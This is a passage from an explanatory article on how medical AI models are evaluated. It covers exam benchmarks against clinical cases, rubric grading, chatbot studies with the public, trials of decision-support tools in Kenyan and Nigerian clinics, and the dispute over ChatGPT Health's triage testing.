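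Wang and colleagues also ran a pilot to test whether models did worse on newer cases. GPT-5 got up to 45 per cent of older cases right, but its score was nearly ten percentage points lower on cases published after its training data ended. The older reports may have been in its training data, or the newer cases may have depended on newer medicine. In either case, a model's score on a public question set from 2020, such as MedQA, would overstate its performance on new patients.

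Several models took both LiveClin and the Chinese exam questions that Zheng and colleagues used, so it is possible to compare the two:

| Model | Chinese exam questions | LiveClin cases fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.3% | 15.6% |

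The model with the best exam score also did best on LiveClin, but the other models ranked differently on the two tests. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 17 points on the exam questions, yet the two were level on LiveClin. The two teams may have used different versions of some models, and LiveClin's images could explain part of the difference. Still, a hospital that had paid more for GPT-4o because of its exam score would have got no better results on these cases.

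### Where models match or beat doctors

On some tests closer to clinical practice, models do at least as well as their exam scores suggest. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments, mostly with o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. Kim and Yoon put o1-preview's MedQA score at 96 per cent.

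In the first experiment, the model had to write its own list of possible diagnoses for each of 143 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 78 per cent of cases and at the top in 52 per cent. Earlier researchers had tested doctors on 101 of these cases, and the model did better than those doctors. It did about as well on cases published after its training data ended (73.5 per cent) as on earlier ones (79.8 per cent), and the difference could easily be chance, so memory probably doesn't explain the result.

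The most realistic experiment used records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians each read what staff had written at three points in a patient's stay and listed the likely diagnoses. Two other doctors judged the lists and could rarely tell which came from o1. The table shows how often each list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

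| Point in the stay | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. It was right about nine more patients than the first doctor at that stage, and two more at admission. Nobody had rewritten these records for a test, which weakens the argument that models do well only when someone has condensed the case into a neat paragraph.

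But the hospital's staff had already gathered the information, and the doctors in the comparison also worked only from the record, without seeing the patient as they usually would. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release that said the model had beaten doctors at emergency room decisions. He pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, and involved neither real-time decisions nor managing the patient. Brodeur and colleagues themselves note that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, and may not need an exact diagnosis for either.

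The paper's summary also overstates the results with its claim that the model outperformed doctors in all the experiments. On six older diagnostic cases that have never been public, the model's median score was 97 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for doctors using their normal resources. With so few cases, the estimated difference of 20 points had a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 41. The model was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss.

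### Marking answers against a checklist

The largest gap in the paper by Brodeur and colleagues came from five cases about managing patients. Doctors using their normal resources had a median score of 34 per cent, compared with 42 for GPT-4 and 89 for o1-preview. Examiners marked the answers against a rubric that 25 experts had agreed on.

The median of 34 per cent probably reflects a rubric that favoured fuller answers than doctors write. It can't mean that practising doctors mismanage two thirds of their patients. Suppose the rubric offers 20 points, one for each sensible step. A busy doctor who lists only the seven steps she thinks matter scores 35 per cent, while a model that writes two pages and mentions 18 of them scores 90. The model's answer may include something important that she missed, or she may have known all 18 steps and seen no need to list them. Unless the rubric deducts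 points for useless or harmful suggestions, an indiscriminate answer can score as well as a thorough one.

allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, raises this doubt about the 55-point gap and argues that it can't be cleanly put down to the model's superiority over doctors. The doctors' answers also came from an earlier study. A better test would ask doctors and models for answers of the same length, or ask for the three most important steps in order.

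Rubrics are nevertheless a popular way to test models on conversations about health, because many questions, such as those from a worried parent, have no single correct reply. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench, in which doctors write criteria for each conversation and a language model checks whether the reply meets them. Tests like this can reveal differences that exam questions miss, as NAVER's comparison of Gemma with GPT-5.6 Sol did.

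These tests have their own uncertainties. Wu and colleagues object that HealthBench simulates consultations without real clinical text, so it can't show whether a model understands a hospital record. The criteria may favour long replies, as in the management cases. The grader is also a language model, and it may favour the style of models trained like itself. Zheng and colleagues reduced that risk by using two judges from different companies, but both could still favour confident prose. Researchers could check for such biases by having doctors mark a sample of the same replies and reporting how often the doctors disagree with the grader and with each other.

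Even a scale with experts built into it can mislead. In a script concordance test, where a panel's answers set the marks, the highest possible score is well above what a typical expert gets. Take the earlier example of the swollen leg, where seven experts gave one answer, two gave another and one gave a third. The panel's own average mark on that question is:

(7 × 1 + 2 × 2/7 + 1 × 1/7) / 10 ≈ 0.77

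On questions like this, a model that scored 70 per cent would be 30 points short of full marks but only seven points behind the average expert. A model that scored 100 per cent would beat most of the experts, but only by always giving the most popular answer. To do that, it would need a good sense of what doctors usually think, which a model can learn from text, but it would not need to judge uncertain cases any better than they do.

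## Studies of models in conversation and in use

The emergency department records that Brodeur's team gave to o1 were untidy, but staff had already questioned and examined the patients. Someone who consults a chatbot at home has no such record. The model has to ask questions to find out what is wrong, and the person then has to understand its advice and act on it. Researchers studied such conversations first with simulated patients and later with real people, some of them ill.

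### When the model has to ask

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, turned 2,000 written cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA, into conversations. A language model played the patient. It opened with the main complaint and answered questions in everyday language, using the facts in the vignette. The model under test asked questions until it felt ready to give a diagnosis. It also diagnosed the same cases from the full vignette, from the patient's opening words alone, and from a one-paragraph summary of the conversation. GPT-4, the strongest of the four models tested, got these results:

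| What GPT-4 had to work with | Correct with four options | Correct without options |
|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Its own conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The patient's opening words | 52.0% | 13.3% |

GPT-4's questions helped, but with answer options it still scored 19.3 points lower after the conversation than it did with the vignette. A summary containing only what the patient had revealed, written like a vignette, recovered 4.2 of those points. Most of the other 15.1 were probably lost because important findings never came up. Dermatologists who read a sample of the conversations about skin disease judged that GPT-4 had taken a complete relevant history in 71 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent for Mistral, a much smaller model.

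The test was somewhat unfair to the models. The example prompt in Johri and colleagues' paper told them to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history, but did not mention examination findings or test results. The young man with weak limbs could have told a model about his cold, but not about his missing reflexes. Accuracy also fell in conversation in a similar study with neurosurgery board questions, *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, but improved when the researchers added structured access to clinical data.

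No doctors interviewed the simulated patients, so we don't know how much doctors' accuracy would have dropped. Dermatologists answered the skin cases only from vignettes, and scored about the same with answer options (86 per cent) as without them (87 per cent). The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of their drop is out of date.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues used real people instead of simulated patients in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in a journal in 2026. They had released the results in 2025 under the title *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

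The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used one language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Each person played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

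When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group, which was not given the models, chose the right action about as often as the people using them and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

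Information got lost in both directions between users and the model. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7 per cent of the time when it had the whole scenario, but only 65.7 per cent of the time in conversation, a drop of 29 points. Fewer than 34.5 per cent of its users' final answers included a relevant condition, a further drop of at least 31 points.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them the person's first message left out important information, and only seven of those people supplied more of it later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

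Users also had trouble picking out the good suggestions. Across all the conversations, 34.0 per cent of the conditions that the models suggested were relevant, compared with 38.7 per cent of those that users listed at the end. Users did hardly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

The fall from 95 per cent may look larger than it was, because naming one relevant condition was enough to score. This favoured longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer, since people wrote both sets of answers.

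### Why the result belongs to the pair

The 34.5 per cent is the result of these people using these models through this chat window, and changing any of the three could change it. It is not GPT-4o's own score or a measure of what British adults know about medicine. A user who typed in the whole scenario would probably have got a good answer, and a model that asked whether the headache had come on suddenly might have made up for a vague first message.

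The users' omissions don't excuse the models' errors, even though the models evidently had the knowledge. Patients leave things out when they talk to doctors as well. A doctor gets no credit for a diagnosis she would have made if the patient had mentioned the right symptom, because part of her job is to ask.

Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario.

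Simulated users were not a much better guide. When language models took the participants' place, they named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and they did well on different scenarios than people did. This is also a problem for the experiment by Johri and colleagues, because real patients may be harder to interview than its simulated patient, which almost never gave a wrong answer to a question that the vignette covered.

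Bean's participants were healthy people paid £2.25 each to act as patients. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and has more reason to read the advice carefully, but may also be too frightened or too ill to type much.

### Clinicians with a model

The evidence is mixed on whether professionals use a model's advice better than the public does. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 randomised trial by Goh's team in which access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. They also cite a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists did no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better.

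The largest trial with real patients took place in Kenya, at 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Most patients at these clinics see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes, and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

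Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent). The raw failure rate was therefore slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with it (odds ratio 0.77). The confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, the value for no difference between the groups.

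The reversal could be explained by how differently the two groups' patients were distributed across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it is.

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, but the true figure could be anywhere from 13 prevented to one caused. The trial was too small to detect a benefit of five per 1,000 reliably. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, each group would need roughly this many patients:

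(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

That is more than twice as many patients as the trial had, and the number needed is actually higher because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The trial therefore does not rule out a benefit that would matter to a health system, especially as the model cost about four US cents per patient.

Other results were more clearly favourable. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the recorded diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) when the clinician had used the tool. They also rated 92 per cent of a sample of 1,000 serious warnings as safe and appropriate, and found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child whose diagnosis a specialist later confirmed.

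But clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of those 1,000 warnings, and the experts thought 72 per cent of the decisions about whether to follow them were unjustified. Kucharski describes another analysis, of almost 1,500 visits to Kenyan clinics, in which clinicians ignored just over 60 per cent of a model's suggested edits to their notes. When they acted on its advice, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than beneficial ones.

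### Better notes or better care

The Kenyan experts judged diagnoses and plans from the clinicians' notes. An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), also relied on later reviews of records. Like a candidate reading a vignette, a reviewer sees only what someone else wrote down. If the clinician never asked about a symptom, the reviewer cannot tell from the notes that it is missing.

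Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked around this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient and drafted a plan, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment. The physician later compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections.

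The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The revised plans included fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions, and they did not detect significantly more illness.

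The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that agreed with the physician, so their review did little to separate good advice from bad.

Missing information was only part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

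Physicians make mistakes, so their choices are an imperfect standard, although the laboratory tests support the same conclusion. The patients were also unusually difficult for these health workers, who would normally have referred 77 per cent of them to a physician. The model's advice never affected anyone's treatment, so the study can't show whether patients would have recovered sooner. Even so, the study is a good reason to be cautious about any trial that reports only that notes improved.

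### The dispute over triage

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care, starting within days of the launch. The researchers wrote 60 cases as messages from a patient and sent each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now), even if it would normally ask a question first.

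Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the tool under-triaged more than half of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than doctors thought necessary. That figure is based on 64 answers about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. The tool under-triaged in 33 of those answers, 28 of which concerned asthma. The team also tested four textbook emergencies, including a stroke and meningitis, and the tool did not under-triage in any of the 128 answers. Across all six conditions, the under-triage rate was 33 out of 192, or 17 per cent.

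One of the journal's reviewers had pointed out before publication that the study included few emergencies, and had suggested letting the model answer in its own words. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied to similar criticism that the tool was unlikely to do better with real users' messages, because the study's cases were clear and complete.

OpenAI objected that the test had prevented the model from asking questions. A member of its health team, quoted by Kucharski, said that when OpenAI repeated the test without this restriction, the model asked for more context in over 80 per cent of the worrying cases. Asking was sensible, but it doesn't show that the model would have given the right advice once it had the answers.

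Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 cases to six other models, because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia. They changed the wording of the cases, the form of the answer, or both. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the asthma and ketoacidosis cases:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
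|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Letter only | 20.8% |

The rate more than doubled when the models answered the rewritten cases in free text instead of with a letter. Much of the difference seems to come from converting the free-text answers into grades. In one ketoacidosis case, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The language models that graded these answers often scored them as C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". The models being tested chose D every time when they had to give a letter.

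Free text doesn't always lower the score. In a smaller experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues initially concluded from this experiment that natural conversation improves triage, but withdrew that general claim after the larger experiment. They also say they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how graders scored it.

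Whether conditional advice counts as a mistake depends on what the patient does next. Someone with a ketone meter who follows the instructions may reach hospital in time. But many of Bean's participants failed to use correct suggestions, and a frightened person might be safer if told simply to go now. Neither team let a patient reply, so neither could learn what patients would do with the advice.

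### Trials of models that have since been replaced

Studies with people take so long that the models are often out of date when the results appear. Bean's participants used their chatbots in the autumn of 2024, more than a year before the journal article. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but its results came out in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6. Ramaswamy's team used written cases instead of patients, which allowed them to publish within seven weeks of testing ChatGPT Health.

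The findings about people should stay valid longer than the findings about models, because patients will still leave out symptoms and busy clinicians will still misjudge which warnings to follow. A newer model could make up for some of this by asking better questions. Of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 37 per cent contained at least one direct question to the patient, ranging from 17 per cent for Claude Opus to 52 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

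Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose using conversations in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance to test whether such questions lead to better advice. Developers could feasibly repeat a test like this with every new model. But a scripted patient always understands the question and never forgets a symptom, so researchers would still occasionally need to repeat Bean's experiment with real people.
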